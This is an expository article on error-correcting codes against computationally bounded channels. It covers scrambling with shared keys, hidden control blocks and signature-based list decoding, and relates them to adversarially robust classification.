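# Error correction against computationally bounded channels and its use in robust classification

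## Codes, noisy channels and robust classifiers

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of its symbols have changed on the way. The theory goes back to work by Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming around 1950, and it sets firm limits on recovery. Once the fraction of changed symbols passes a certain point, no receiver can be sure what the sender meant. Those limits assume that whatever changes the symbols has unlimited time to find the most damaging changes. In 1994 the computer scientist Richard Lipton suggested dropping that assumption. Researchers have since built codes that recover from more errors than the classical limits allow, as long as an efficient algorithm picks the errors.

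Machine learning has a problem that looks similar to correcting errors on a noisy channel. Small deliberate changes to an input often cause a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, to choose the wrong label. In about 2018, theorists began to build classification tasks out of codes and cryptography. Some asked whether a classifier could withstand every attack that a computer can find in reasonable time, even if there are damaging changes that no computer will find in that time.

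### A five-bit code

*Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory* (Sudan, 2025) illustrates the need for codes with the message "WE ARE NOT READY", which one wrong letter turns into "WE ARE NOW READY". The simplest remedy is to repeat the message. If the message is a single bit and the sender transmits it five times, 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. These strings are called codewords. The information rate R is the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword, which is 1/5 here.

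The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The codewords 00000 and 11111 are at distance 5. The string 01001 is at distance 2 from 00000 and distance 3 from 11111, so a receiver that gets it decodes it as 0. This majority rule decodes correctly after any two changes but fails after any three. The error rate is the fraction of the codeword's symbols that change, so this code tolerates an error rate of 2/5.

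Repetition protects long messages less well than that figure suggests. If each bit of a 1,000-bit message is repeated five times, the codeword has 5,000 symbols, but three changes to the same block of five can still destroy a bit of the message. The guarantee therefore covers only two changes in 5,000. Good codes avoid this by making every part of the codeword depend on much of the message. The number of errors the best codes can handle depends on where the errors come from.

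### Random noise and worst-case noise

In Shannon's model the noise is random. The standard example for bits is a channel that flips each one independently with probability p. With p = 0.1, the five-bit code fails a little less than 1% of the time. Longer codes can push the failure probability as close to zero as the sender likes, at any rate below a number called the capacity of the channel:

capacity = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

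The binary entropy function H appears in the capacity, 1−H(p), because it determines the number of likely error patterns. The channel flips about pn bits of an n-bit codeword, and there are roughly 2^(H(p)n) ways to place those flips. Each codeword therefore needs about that many received words for itself. There are 2^n words of length n, so there is room for about 2^((1−H(p))n) codewords. The capacity is 0.53 at p = 0.1 and 0.19 at p = 1/4, and it reaches zero only at p = 1/2, when the output is independent of the input.

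In Hamming's model, the channel may change any symbols up to a fixed fraction, and the code must correct every such pattern of errors. The sender therefore doesn't need to know how the noise behaves. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2018) gives an example of the risk in assuming a noise pattern: certain codes that reach Shannon's capacity when errors are independent fail badly when the same errors come in long runs. A worst-case guarantee covers both situations, but it requires a much lower rate, as a short argument about pairs of codewords shows.

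### The midpoint between two codewords

If a code's minimum distance d is even, some pair of codewords differs in exactly d positions. Changing half of those positions in one codeword to match the other gives a word at distance d/2 from both. If the channel may make d/2 changes, this word could have come from either message, and no decoder can tell which, however much computing power it has. Unique decoding, which means recovering exactly the message sent, therefore can't be guaranteed at d/2 errors. With fewer errors it always works in principle, because only one codeword is that close to the received word.

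A worst-case channel can corrupt a codeword into such a midpoint, which random noise almost never does. The limits in Hamming's model therefore depend on how far apart the codewords in a large set can be.

The minimum distance of a large binary code is at most about half its length. Micali, Peikert and colleagues state this limit, the Plotkin bound, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*: among any 2n + 1 binary strings of length n, some two differ in fewer than n/2 positions. At any one position, two strings drawn at random from a large collection disagree at most about half the time, because there are only two symbols. The average distance between strings is therefore at most about n/2, and at least one pair is no farther apart than the average. A string midway between that pair differs from each in at most about n/4 positions, so no binary code of positive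 rate can guarantee unique decoding at a worst-case error rate of 1/4.

"Positive rate" means that R stays above some fixed positive number as the codewords get longer. Such a code has 2^(Rn) codewords, which exceeds 2n + 1 once n is large enough. The five-bit repetition code can tolerate errors in 2/5 of its bits only because it has just two codewords.

Larger alphabets allow codewords to be farther apart, because two strings can differ almost everywhere. The limit is the Singleton bound, which Sudan proves by the pigeonhole principle. If the message has k symbols from an alphabet of size q, there are q^k codewords but only q^(k−1) possibilities for their first k − 1 symbols. Two codewords must therefore agree on all of those positions, and they can differ in at most the remaining n − k + 1. As a fraction of n, that is essentially 1 − R. By the midpoint argument, unique decoding works up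 to an error rate of at most half that, (1 − R)/2. Silbak and Wichs point out in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors* that a receiver who only needs to detect errors can go up to 1 − R, because the channel can fool that receiver only by turning one codeword into another.

The Singleton bound is tight. Reed–Solomon codes treat the k message symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k and send the polynomial's values at n distinct points. Two different such polynomials agree in at most k − 1 points, so their codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 places, which meets the bound. The construction requires an alphabet with at least n symbols.

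No exact formula is known for the best rate of binary codes below the 1/4 threshold. At a worst-case error rate of 0.1, for example, any two codewords must differ in at least about a fifth of their positions. A greedy argument from the 1950s shows that such codes exist with rate 0.28, and an upper bound from 1977 rules out rates above 0.47. If the same fraction of bits is flipped at random instead, code rates up to 0.53 are possible. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) lowers the upper bound at every distance, the first such general improvement in nearly five decades, but a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds.

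### List decoding

In the late 1950s, Peter Elias and John Wozencraft proposed letting the decoder return a short list of candidate messages and counting it as a success if the right one is on the list. A word halfway between two codewords is then no longer a problem, because the decoder returns both. Problems arise only when too many codewords are close to a single received word.

Over large alphabets, Sudan explains, efficient algorithms can list-decode at error rates up to 1 − R, twice the limit for unique decoding. At rate 1/2, half of all symbols may be wrong instead of a quarter. For bits, there are codes of every rate below 1 − H(p) for which a list of bounded size always contains the message, even if a worst-case channel changes a fraction p of the bits. This limit on the rate equals Shannon's capacity for random errors, but here the errors need not be random.

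Binary codes that can be list-decoded at rates near 1 − H(p) exist, but efficient list decoding at these rates is a long-standing open problem, and *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) still describes it as unsolved. This affects some of the codes against bounded channels, which use a list decoder as a component and inherit its rate.

List decoding also leaves the receiver with several candidate messages, only one of which was sent. To pick the right one, the receiver needs extra information that the channel cannot forge or exploit.

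### A channel with limited computing time

Lipton's *A new approach to information theory* (1994) kept Hamming's limit on the number of errors and added a limit on computation. The channel may read the whole codeword and then change any symbols up to a given fraction, but it must compute the changes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the codeword's length. Lipton claimed that codes that are good only on average, against random noise, also suffice for worst-case performance against this channel.

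Lipton later explained the motivation in a blog post, *Worst Case Complexity* (2009). He called the worst-case channel a "genius" because it can read every bit and compute for unlimited time before choosing what to corrupt. He found it hard to believe that real noise, which comes from things like sunspots, electrical effects and reflected signals, behaves this way. He called the channel that corrupts bits by flipping coins "dumb" by comparison. He wanted a "reasonable" channel between the two, and modelled it as a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time. *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes in Computationally Bounded Channels* (Blocki, Gandikota and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same model for codes that let a reader recover a single symbol without reading the whole codeword.

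The case for modelling channels as computationally bounded seems strong for both natural noise and deliberate attacks. Micali and colleagues posit that efficient computation can reproduce any natural process, which would make every real channel bounded. Guruswami and Smith say more modestly that, apart from the purely adversarial channel, they know of no channel in the information theory literature that needs more than linear time to implement. For deliberate attacks, Silbak and Wichs argue that a designer can safely assume an error pattern will not occur if finding it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Polynomial time is also a generous limit, since it includes running times like n^100, which no machine could manage for codewords of useful length.

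It is less obvious that limiting the channel's computation helps. Computing the midpoint of two codewords takes almost no time. The only part of the attack that might be hard is finding a second codeword close to the one in transit, and if the code is fixed and public, somebody can do that once, in advance, for one bad message. Silbak and Wichs use this to show that an ordinary deterministic code does no better against bounded channels than against unbounded ones, at least if the channel's program may contain information that depends on the code, because the channel's designer can write the bad message and its error pattern into the program.

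So the encoding has to involve something that the channel's designer could not have known in advance. In Lipton's construction, the sender scrambles the codeword using a secret shared with the receiver. Lipton (2010), in *Strong Codes For Weak Channels*, calls removing that shared secret "extremely important", and much of the later work on codes is an attempt to do so.

### Three tools from cryptography

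The constructions rely on three standard tools.

A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a tiny probability of finding an input that produces that output. Cryptographers treat the existence of such functions as their weakest standard assumption, because almost everything else in the field requires it.

A digital signature is a short tag that the holder of a secret signing key attaches to a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public verification key. No efficient party without the signing key can produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing tags for many other messages.

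A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string with noticeable advantage.

If one-way functions exist, so do signatures and pseudorandom generators. An unbounded party can defeat all three by trying every possible input, signature or seed until one fits. They are useful here because a construction that depends on them can be secure against every efficient channel and still fail against an unbounded one. Theorists call a proved gap of this kind a separation.

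### Attacking a classifier

A classifier h takes an input x, for example a string of bits, and outputs a label such as 0 or 1. Its ordinary error, or risk, is the probability that h(x) differs from the correct label y on a fresh example. A definition of robustness must also specify what an attacker may do. The simplest restriction is a perturbation budget b, under which the attacker may replace x with any x′ at Hamming distance at most b.

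Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define robustness through a game, as cryptographers do for signatures and encryption. It runs as follows:

1. A challenger draws training examples from a distribution and runs a learning algorithm on them, which produces the classifier h.
2. The challenger draws a fresh test example x with its label y and gives both to the attacker.
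3. The attacker may query h on inputs of its choice and draw further examples from the distribution. It then returns an input x′.

A classifier h may output a special symbol ⋆ instead of a label to flag an input as tampered with. If the attacker changes x to x′, it wins when x′ is within the budget and h(x′) is neither y nor ⋆. If the attacker returns x unchanged, it wins whenever h(x) is not y, so a flag counts as a mistake. Otherwise, a classifier could flag unchanged inputs without penalty, and its risk under attack might be lower than its ordinary risk.

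The adversarial risk of a classifier is the highest probability of winning that any permitted attacker can achieve. If the attacker is restricted only by the budget, this is the probability that a misclassified input exists within that budget of the original input x. Garg and colleagues add a second version, in which the attacker must also be efficient. A classifier is computationally robust with risk at most α if every attacker of polynomial size wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the input length. This definition allows many misclassified inputs near x, provided that efficient attackers rarely find them.

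The attacker wins the game if h(x′) differs from the label of the original x. An alternative definition compares h(x′) with the correct label of x′ itself. For photographs the two conditions are equivalent, as long as a small change never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. In an artificial task, where the label may be any function of the input, x and x′ can have different correct labels, so a result proved under one condition need not hold under the other.

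The majority rule for the five-bit code is a small classifier that labels each five-bit input 0 or 1. If every test input is either 00000 or 11111, an attacker who can flip at most two bits can't cause a misclassification, but one who can flip three bits can, just as with errors on a channel. If the test inputs also include 00011 with label 0, an attacker can cause that input to be misclassified by flipping a single bit.

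The example suggests how to match the parts of the two problems:

| Sending a message | Classifying an input |
|---|---|
| Message | Label |
| Codeword | Input |
| Channel that changes a limited fraction of the symbols | Attacker who changes a limited number of positions |
| Decoder | Classifier |

On this reading, unique decoding corresponds to giving the correct label despite the attack, and error detection corresponds to raising the flag ⋆. The match is loosest in the codeword row, because a sender can choose codewords that are far apart, whereas the inputs to most classifiers occur naturally and can't be chosen this way.

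## Scrambling the codeword with secret randomness

A worst-case channel is harmful mainly because it can choose where the errors go. In the first codes against bounded channels, starting with Lipton's in 1994, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a secret way to shuffle the codeword. The channel can still flip as many bits as its limit allows, but it can't target particular parts of the original codeword.

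When each bit of the 1,000-bit message is repeated five times, three flips in one block could damage the message. If the sender first puts the 5,000 symbols into a secret random order, three flips land in the same block with a probability of only about one in two million. But the channel can read the shuffled symbols. If the message is a single 1 among 999 zeros, the shuffled codeword contains exactly five 1s, and the channel can tell that they come from the same block. The sender therefore has to hide the values of the symbols as well as their order.

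### From chosen errors to random errors

In *Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits*, Smith (2006) uses both a random permutation π of the n positions and a random n-bit string a, called the mask, as the secret. The symbol ⊕ means adding two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.

1. The sender encodes the message m with a code C that corrects random errors, which gives the codeword C(m).
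2. The sender rearranges the bits with the inverse permutation π⁻¹, adds the mask, and transmits π⁻¹(C(m)) ⊕ a.
3. The channel flips at most pn bits. This amounts to adding an error pattern e, which has a 1 at every flipped position and a 0 elsewhere.
4. The receiver adds the mask again, which cancels it, and applies π to undo the rearrangement. The result is C(m) ⊕ π(e).
5. The receiver runs the ordinary decoder for C.

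The decoder in the last step has to correct π(e) rather than e. Because the mask is uniformly random, every string of n bits is equally likely to be transmitted, whatever the message and the permutation are. The transmitted string therefore contains no information about π, and the channel's choice of e can't depend on π. The permutation then moves the errors to random positions, even if the channel is given the message.

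The resulting noise differs slightly from Shannon's because the channel chooses the number of errors, and only their positions are random. Smith shows that this difference hardly matters for a decoder that never does worse with fewer errors, because the failure probability is exponentially small to begin with and grows by at most a factor of about √n.

For C, Smith uses concatenated codes, which David Forney introduced in the 1960s. The sender encodes the message with an outer code, such as a Reed–Solomon code, and then encodes each symbol of the result with a short inner code. The receiver decodes each short block by trying every possibility. If the errors are random, only a few blocks are decoded incorrectly, and the outer code corrects those. These codes need the scrambling because a channel that could choose where to put its errors would corrupt far more blocks than the outer code can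 correct.

Scrambling doesn't reduce the number of errors, so the error rate must still be limited. Yasunaga (2018), in *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity*, considers channels with no such limit and finds that computational simplicity alone doesn't make their errors correctable. If one-way functions exist, an efficient channel can add a pseudorandom error pattern to the codeword that prevents any efficient decoder from recovering the message, even though the pattern depends on neither the code nor the codeword.

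### An example at error rate 0.11

Suppose the codeword has 10,000 bits and the channel may flip 1,100 of them. The capacity, 1 − H(0.11), is almost exactly 1/2, so with scrambling the sender can transmit messages of up to about 5,000 bits.

Without a shared secret, a code that corrects every pattern of 1,100 errors needs codewords that differ in more than 2,200 positions. The greedy argument from the 1950s, known as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, guarantees such codes at rate 1 − H(2p), which here is 1 − H(0.22), or about 0.24, so the message has about 2,400 bits. Ruzomberka, Wang and Love (2022), in *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations*, still give this as the best known achievable rate against a channel that sees everything, and Smith notes that codes with efficient decoders do worse. Better codes may exist, but the upper bound from 1977 rules out rates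 above about 0.42 at this error rate, so scrambling achieves a higher rate than any code that corrects every such pattern without a shared secret.

The advantage is larger at higher error rates. At p = 0.3, no ordinary binary code of positive rate guarantees unique decoding, while scrambling still allows a rate of about 0.12.

### The length of the key

The simplest version of the method needs a very long secret. Protecting one 5,000-bit message takes nearly 120,000 secret bits for a random permutation of 10,000 positions and another 10,000 for the mask.

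Ding, Gopalan and Lipton (2004), in *Error correction against computationally bounded adversaries*, the full version of Lipton's 1994 paper, use a pseudorandom generator to shorten the secret randomness. The two parties share only a short seed, of length n^α for any fixed α > 0, and expand it into the permutation and the mask. Shaltiel and Silbak (2016), in *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, explain why a pseudorandom mask is good enough. Suppose some efficient channel caused noticeably more decoding failures with the pseudorandom mask than with a truly random one. Then running the channel and the decoder, and checking whether the right message came out, would be an efficient test for telling the two masks apart, and a pseudorandom generator rules out such tests.

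This step relies on the limit on the channel's computation, but a limit on memory can replace it. In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels*, Lipton recalls an unpublished paper he wrote with Zvi Galil, Moti Yung and Xiangdong Yu about channels whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the codeword's length. For those channels, Noam Nisan's generator works without any unproved assumption.

Ding, Gopalan and Lipton also treat large alphabets, where the gains are more modest. According to Micali and colleagues, their method with Reed–Solomon codes of rate R corrects error rates up to the smaller of 1 − √R and 1 − 2R. At rate 1/4, this is half of all symbols, compared with 3/8 for ordinary unique decoding, but there is no gain at rates of 1/3 and above.

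Smith shortens the description of the permutation without cryptography. The decoder for a concatenated code works on short blocks, so the permutation doesn't need to be completely random. It is enough that the new locations of any t positions are distributed almost as they would be under a completely random permutation, for a t somewhat smaller than n. Such a permutation takes far fewer than n bits to describe, so the mask makes up nearly all of the key.

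Michael Langberg showed in *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect* (2004) that a much shorter key suffices in principle, even against an unbounded channel. Langberg calls codes with a shared secret "private codes". In Smith's simple proof of the result, the sender uses the key to compute a short authentication tag, attaches it to the message, and encodes both with a list-decodable code. The receiver decodes to a list of at most L candidates and keeps the one whose tag is valid. If the channel can forge a tag for a given wrong candidate with probability at most ε/L, then it can forge one for at least one wrong candidate on the list with probability at most ε. The key needs about 4 log₂ n + 2 log₂(1/ε) bits, or 93 bits for n = 10,000 and a failure probability of one in a million. However, the receiver needs an efficient list decoder for binary codes at rates near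 1 − H(p), which is the open problem described earlier.

The table compares these methods at p = 0.11. The small constant δ is the amount by which the rate falls short of capacity.

| Method | Rate | Length of shared secret in bits | Secure against unbounded channels | Efficient decoder known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code at the Gilbert–Varshamov bound | 0.24 | none | yes | no |
| Random permutation and mask | near 0.50 | n log₂ n + n | yes | yes |
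| Partly random permutation and random mask | near 0.50 | (1 + δ)n | yes | yes |
| Pseudorandom permutation and mask | near 0.50 | n^α | no | yes |
| Authentication tag and list decoding | near 0.50 | 4 log₂ n + 2 log₂(1/ε) | yes | no |

### Objections to a shared secret

Micali and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that none of this work made essential use of Lipton's computational assumption. With a truly random permutation and mask, scrambling works even against a channel with unlimited computing time, because the proof doesn't depend on how long the channel can compute. Limiting the channel's computing time only allows a shorter key, so the scheme still needs a shared secret.

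This seems to describe the work up to then accurately. A shorter key is still useful, but it doesn't help two parties who can't share one. They would have to meet beforehand or agree on a key over the same noisy channel.

Sharing a key once isn't enough either, because the parties can't safely reuse it. If the sender transmits two codewords under the same permutation and mask, the channel can add them, which cancels the mask and leaves π⁻¹(C(m₁) ⊕ C(m₂)). A channel that knows both messages can compare this string with C(m₁) ⊕ C(m₂) and learn about the permutation. The parties therefore need a fresh stretch of key, or of pseudorandom bits, for each message, and they must agree on which stretch comes next. If one message gets lost, the receiver uses the wrong stretch for later messages and decodes them incorrectly. The sender could attach a counter to each message, but the channel can corrupt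 the counter too.

### Hiding the key inside the codeword

Guruswami and Smith first presented a way to do without the shared secret in 2010. For every message, the sender draws fresh random seeds for the permutation and the mask and transmits them as part of the codeword. The receiver starts with no information that the channel lacks. This seems contradictory, as Shaltiel and Silbak explain, because the receiver has to be able to find the seeds, but a channel that can find them will concentrate its errors there and destroy them.

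The sender encodes, shuffles and masks the message as before, then cuts the result into short blocks of length proportional to log n. The sender encodes the seeds separately, with high redundancy, into control blocks of the same length. A further seed determines where these control blocks go among the others. They make up only a small fraction of the codeword, so they reduce the rate only slightly. The encoding of each control block also uses fresh random bits, so that the block looks random to any channel below a certain size.

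To a channel of that size, the whole codeword looks like a random string, even given the message. The channel can't distinguish control blocks from message blocks, so it can't target the control blocks. If it flips a fraction p of all bits, then for any small ε, at least a fraction ε of the blocks have an error rate of at most p + ε. Because the control blocks are at random places, a similar fraction of them will also have an error rate that low, and the encoding of the seeds is redundant enough for the receiver to recover them from those blocks alone.

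The receiver doesn't know where the control blocks are, so it tries to decode every block as a control block. If the channel chooses its errors without looking at the codeword, this procedure recovers the seeds and then the message, which gives unique decoding at any rate below 1 − H(p). A channel that reads the codeword can instead overwrite some blocks with valid control blocks that contain false seeds. The receiver then finds several candidate sets of seeds, decodes the message under each, and gets a list of possible messages.

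For every error rate p below 1/2, every ε above zero and every exponent c, Guruswami and Smith obtain a code with the following properties:

- The rate is at least 1 − H(p) − ε.
- The code works against every channel that a circuit of size n^c can implement, which means roughly that the channel performs at most n^c elementary operations.
- With probability approaching 1 as n grows, the receiver's list contains the message. The length of the list depends on ε but not on n.
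- Encoding and decoding take polynomial time, with an exponent that grows in proportion to c.

Unlike scrambling with a shared key, this method works only if the channel is computationally bounded, because an unbounded channel could recognise the control blocks and destroy them.

The sender and receiver build the code from a long random string, which is drawn once at the start. The string can be public, so the channel may know it. There is a small probability that the string yields a bad code, and Guruswami and Smith know of no efficient way to check for this.

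### Why a list is necessary above 1/4

Guruswami and Smith also prove that no binary code of this kind with positive rate can guarantee unique decoding when p exceeds 1/4. Their attack is a randomized version of moving a codeword to the midpoint between two others, and takes very little computation.

The channel's designer picks a random message in advance, encodes it and stores the resulting codeword s in the channel. When the real codeword c arrives, the channel reads it one bit at a time, leaving the bit unchanged where c and s agree and outputting a random bit where they differ. The received word is an even mixture of the two codewords, and it has the same distribution as if the sender had transmitted s and the channel had stored c. No decoder can tell the two cases apart, so any decoder is wrong at least about half the time.

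Two random codewords differ in at most n/2 positions on average, by the same counting as in the Plotkin bound. The channel flips about half of those positions, at most n/4 on average. It can stay within a strict limit of (1/4 + ν)n flips by counting them and stopping at the limit, which requires only about log n bits of memory. It still causes a decoding error with probability at least a constant times ν. Since the attack needs so little computation, no realistic computational limit would exclude it.

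The attack fails if the sender and receiver share a key, because the channel's designer can't produce a second codeword that is valid under that key. The sender can also defeat it by signing messages. Ruzomberka and colleagues instead limit what the channel can observe. In their model, the channel computes a summary of the codeword with a polynomial-size circuit and then has unlimited time to choose the errors. If the summary is shorter than (1 − H(p))n bits, unique decoding is possible at rates up to 1 − H(p) for every p below 1/2. At p = 0.11, the summary can be almost half as long as the codeword. This result assumes a random message that the channel doesn't know, whereas Guruswami and Smith's codes work for messages that the channel knows.

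### Explicit codes and unique decoding

Guruswami and Smith left two main questions open: whether one could build the code without the initial random draw, and whether unique decoding was possible for p below 1/4. Shaltiel and Silbak answered both in a series of papers.

Shaltiel and Silbak's 2016 paper removes the random draw. The hard part is the code for the control blocks, which must both look random and allow list decoding. Guruswami and Smith had required the list to contain few pairs of a message and the random bits used to encode it. Shaltiel and Silbak noticed that a short list of messages is enough, even if many choices of random bits lead to the same block. They meet this weaker requirement by adding the output of a pseudorandom generator to a suitable small code.

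The result assumes that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. An assumption of roughly this type is unavoidable. Suppose a code without any random draw works against circuits of size n^c but not against unbounded channels. A channel could defeat the code in exponential time by trying every error pattern until one causes a failure. Finding that pattern is then a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not by circuits of size n^c. The 2016 paper needs no complexity assumption for channels that read the codeword once with logarithmic memory.

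*Explicit Uniquely Decodable Codes for Space Bounded Channels That Achieve List-Decoding Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2020) then achieved unique decoding at rate 1 − H(p) for every p below 1/4, against channels with limited memory. *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022) extended this to channels that are polynomial-size circuits, again with an initial random draw. *Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2023) removed the draw, but under a stronger hardness assumption about nondeterministic circuits, which may also guess part of their input.

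In the example with p = 0.11, these codes recover the exact message at rates close to 0.50 without a shared secret. Against an unbounded channel, the rate would have to stay below about 0.42.

### A code that outcomputes its channel

All of these codes that work without a shared secret against polynomial-size channels require the sender and receiver to have more computing power than the channel. In Guruswami and Smith's construction, the receiver decodes a control block by trying every message and every string of random bits that could have produced it. A channel with enough time for the same search could find the control blocks and overwrite all of them without exceeding its error limit, because they take up so little of the codeword.

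The search also takes a great deal of computation. Each control block uses at least 10 log₂ n random bits, so there are at least n^10 possibilities to try. For a codeword of 10,000 bits, that is 10^40 trials per block, even if the channel takes only about n steps. A more careful analysis could probably lower the exponent, but as it stands the construction shows what is possible in principle and is not practical.

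The proof has the same weakness as the construction. As with the pseudorandom mask, the proof turns a successful channel into a test that runs the channel and then part of the decoder. The generator has to withstand this test, so it must be secure against more computation than the channel alone uses. With a shared key this is not a problem, because a cryptographic generator withstands every polynomial-time test and the decoder's running time can stay fixed. Here the receiver has to recover the seeds by brute force, which rules out a generator that strong. Shaltiel and Silbak write in the 2016 paper that the approach can prove security only against channels too weak to run the decoder. They left open whether a decoder with a fixed running time, say n³, could handle every polynomial-size channel. Later codes with a public seed remove the limitation.

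The 2016 paper contains one partial exception. For small error rates, its codes run in a fixed polynomial time and work against circuits of more than polynomial size, as long as the circuits have constant depth, meaning a fixed number of layers. But such circuits are too weak to carry out the Reed–Solomon decoding that most of these constructions use.

The limitation matters less for natural noise than for a deliberate attacker. Natural noise does not run decoding algorithms, and if Guruswami and Smith are right that realistic channels need only linear time, it is reasonable to assume that the receiver has more computing power than the channel. That assumption is much less reasonable for an attacker, who can read the published decoder and may well have a faster computer than the receiver does.

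## Signing the message and list decoding

The codes of Guruswami and Smith, and those of Shaltiel and Silbak, fail against a channel with more computing power than the receiver. Micali and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2005 by giving the sender a secret that the receiver doesn't need. The sender generates the two keys of a digital signature scheme, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The receiver needs one error-free copy of the verification key. The channel may have a copy too, so that it has the same information as the receiver, and it may compute for longer than the receiver as long as its running time is polynomial. The only unproved assumption is that one-way functions exist.

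The receiver runs a list decoder to find the candidate messages and uses the signature to pick the right one. The signature is difficult to deliver intact because the channel can corrupt it too.

### Why the message and signature share a codeword

Micali and colleagues report that encoding the message and the signature separately and sending the two codewords one after the other gives no improvement, and a short calculation shows why.

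Suppose a transmission has n symbols from a large alphabet, and the channel may change pn of them. If the signature's codeword has pn symbols or fewer, the channel can overwrite all of it, which leaves the receiver with a list and no way to choose from it. The signature's codeword must therefore have more than pn symbols, so fewer than (1 − p)n remain for the encoded message. The channel may instead put all pn errors in the encoded message, leaving fewer than (1 − 2p)n correct symbols there. Even an ideal list decoder needs at least as many correct symbols as the original message contains, so the rate R is below 1 − 2p. Equivalently, p is below (1 − R)/2, the classical limit for unique decoding.

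With a binary alphabet, no decoder can recover a codeword once half its bits are wrong, so each of the two codewords must be longer than 2pn bits. Together they fit into n bits only if p is below 1/4, which is again the classical limit.

Micali and colleagues therefore encode the message and signature together as one string. The list decoder returns complete strings, so the correct message always comes with its full signature.

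### The scheme step by step

1. The sender keeps a counter t, which starts at zero. To send a message m, the sender signs m and t together, which gives a signature σ.
2. The sender encodes m, t and σ as a single string with a list-decodable code, transmits the codeword and adds 1 to the counter.
3. The channel changes some of the symbols, up to the number that the list decoder can handle.
4. The receiver runs the list decoder and gets a list of candidates, each with a message, a counter value and a signature.
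5. The receiver checks every signature with the verification key and discards the candidates that fail.
6. Of the candidates that are left, the receiver outputs the message with the highest counter value. If two different messages share that value, the receiver reports a failure.

Micali and colleagues use a counter to distinguish the current message from old ones. The channel can't sign anything new, but it has seen earlier codewords, whose messages have valid signatures. If it moves the current codeword towards an earlier one, both messages may appear on the list and pass the signature check. The receiver then picks the current message because it has the higher counter value.

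The counter can take any values that keep increasing, so the sender can use a clock, even one that runs fast or slow. The receiver stores nothing between messages. If a message is lost, the receiver can still decode later ones, whereas with scrambling the two parties would lose synchronization. The sender can also use the same counter for any number of receivers.

The counter and signature take up little space. If the code carries k symbols, Micali and colleagues reserve √k for the counter and √k for the signature. With k = 10,000, the two take up 200 symbols, or 2%. This share shrinks as k grows, so the scheme's rate approaches that of the underlying code. However, a signature's security depends on its length, and a short message leaves room only for a weak one. *Cryptographic Error Correction* (Peikert, 2006) also considers signatures whose length is a fixed small fraction of the message.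 These make the scheme more secure but reduce the rate, even as k grows.

### From a wrong decoding to a forged signature

The proof turns a channel that causes wrong decodings into an algorithm, called a forger, that breaks the signature scheme. A forger gets the verification key and can request signatures on messages of its choice. It succeeds if it produces a valid signature on a message for which it never requested one.

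Peikert lets the channel choose every message that the sender encodes, because a real attacker may influence what people send. The channel sees each codeword before it chooses the next message, and it either delivers the codeword with no more than the permitted number of changes or drops it without the receiver noticing. The channel succeeds if the receiver ever decodes a delivered word to anything other than the message the sender had just encoded.

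Suppose some efficient channel succeeds with noticeable probability. The forger runs this channel as a subroutine and plays the part of the sender. When the channel chooses a message m, the forger requests a signature on m and the current counter value t, encodes m, t and the signature, and gives the channel the codeword. The forger has no signing key, but the channel receives exactly what a real sender would have transmitted.

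When the channel returns a corrupted word, the forger list decodes it and checks the signatures, for which it needs only the verification key. The correct candidate is on the list because the channel has kept to its limit. The receiver can therefore go wrong only if the list also contains a candidate that has a valid signature and either

- a counter value higher than t, or
- the counter value t and a message other than m.

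The forger never requested a signature on such a candidate, because it has not yet used any counter value above t and has combined t only with m. The candidate is therefore a forgery, and the forger wins by returning it. The forger is at least as likely to win as the channel is to cause a wrong decoding.

The forger needs only a little more time than the channel, because it adds one run of the list decoder for each message and one signature check for each candidate. It is still efficient, so its success would contradict the security of the signatures. The channel may be more powerful than the receiver because the list decoder runs in a fixed polynomial time, while the signatures are secure against forgers that run in any polynomial time.

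Two parties who already share a key can replace the signature with an authentication tag, as in Smith's proof for private codes. Peikert notes that such tags are usually shorter and faster to compute. The proof is then slightly weaker because the forger can't check the tags and has to pick one of the channel's messages and one candidate from the list at random. This divides its chance of winning by the number of messages times the length of the list. Both numbers are polynomial, so the chance is still noticeable.

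### How many errors the scheme corrects

The only property of the code that the proof uses is its efficient list decoder. If a code can be list-decoded efficiently at some error rate against worst-case channels, the scheme achieves unique decoding at the same error rate against computationally bounded ones, with almost no loss of information rate.

For binary codes, efficient list decoders exist for every error rate below 1/2. The scheme therefore decodes uniquely at error rate 1/2 − γ for any γ > 0, whereas the classical limit is 1/4. It can't reach 1/2, where the capacity is zero even for random noise.

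However, the information rates are low. They are proportional to γ⁸ for the simplest codes that Micali and colleagues mention and to γ⁴ for the best. Shannon's capacity is proportional to γ² near this limit, and scrambling with a shared key comes close to that capacity. Halving γ divides the capacity by about 4 but divides the rate of even the best of these codes by 16. The rates are low because efficient list decoding for bits is an open problem. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* names no efficient codes beyond the Blokh–Zyablov bound, which is well short of capacity.

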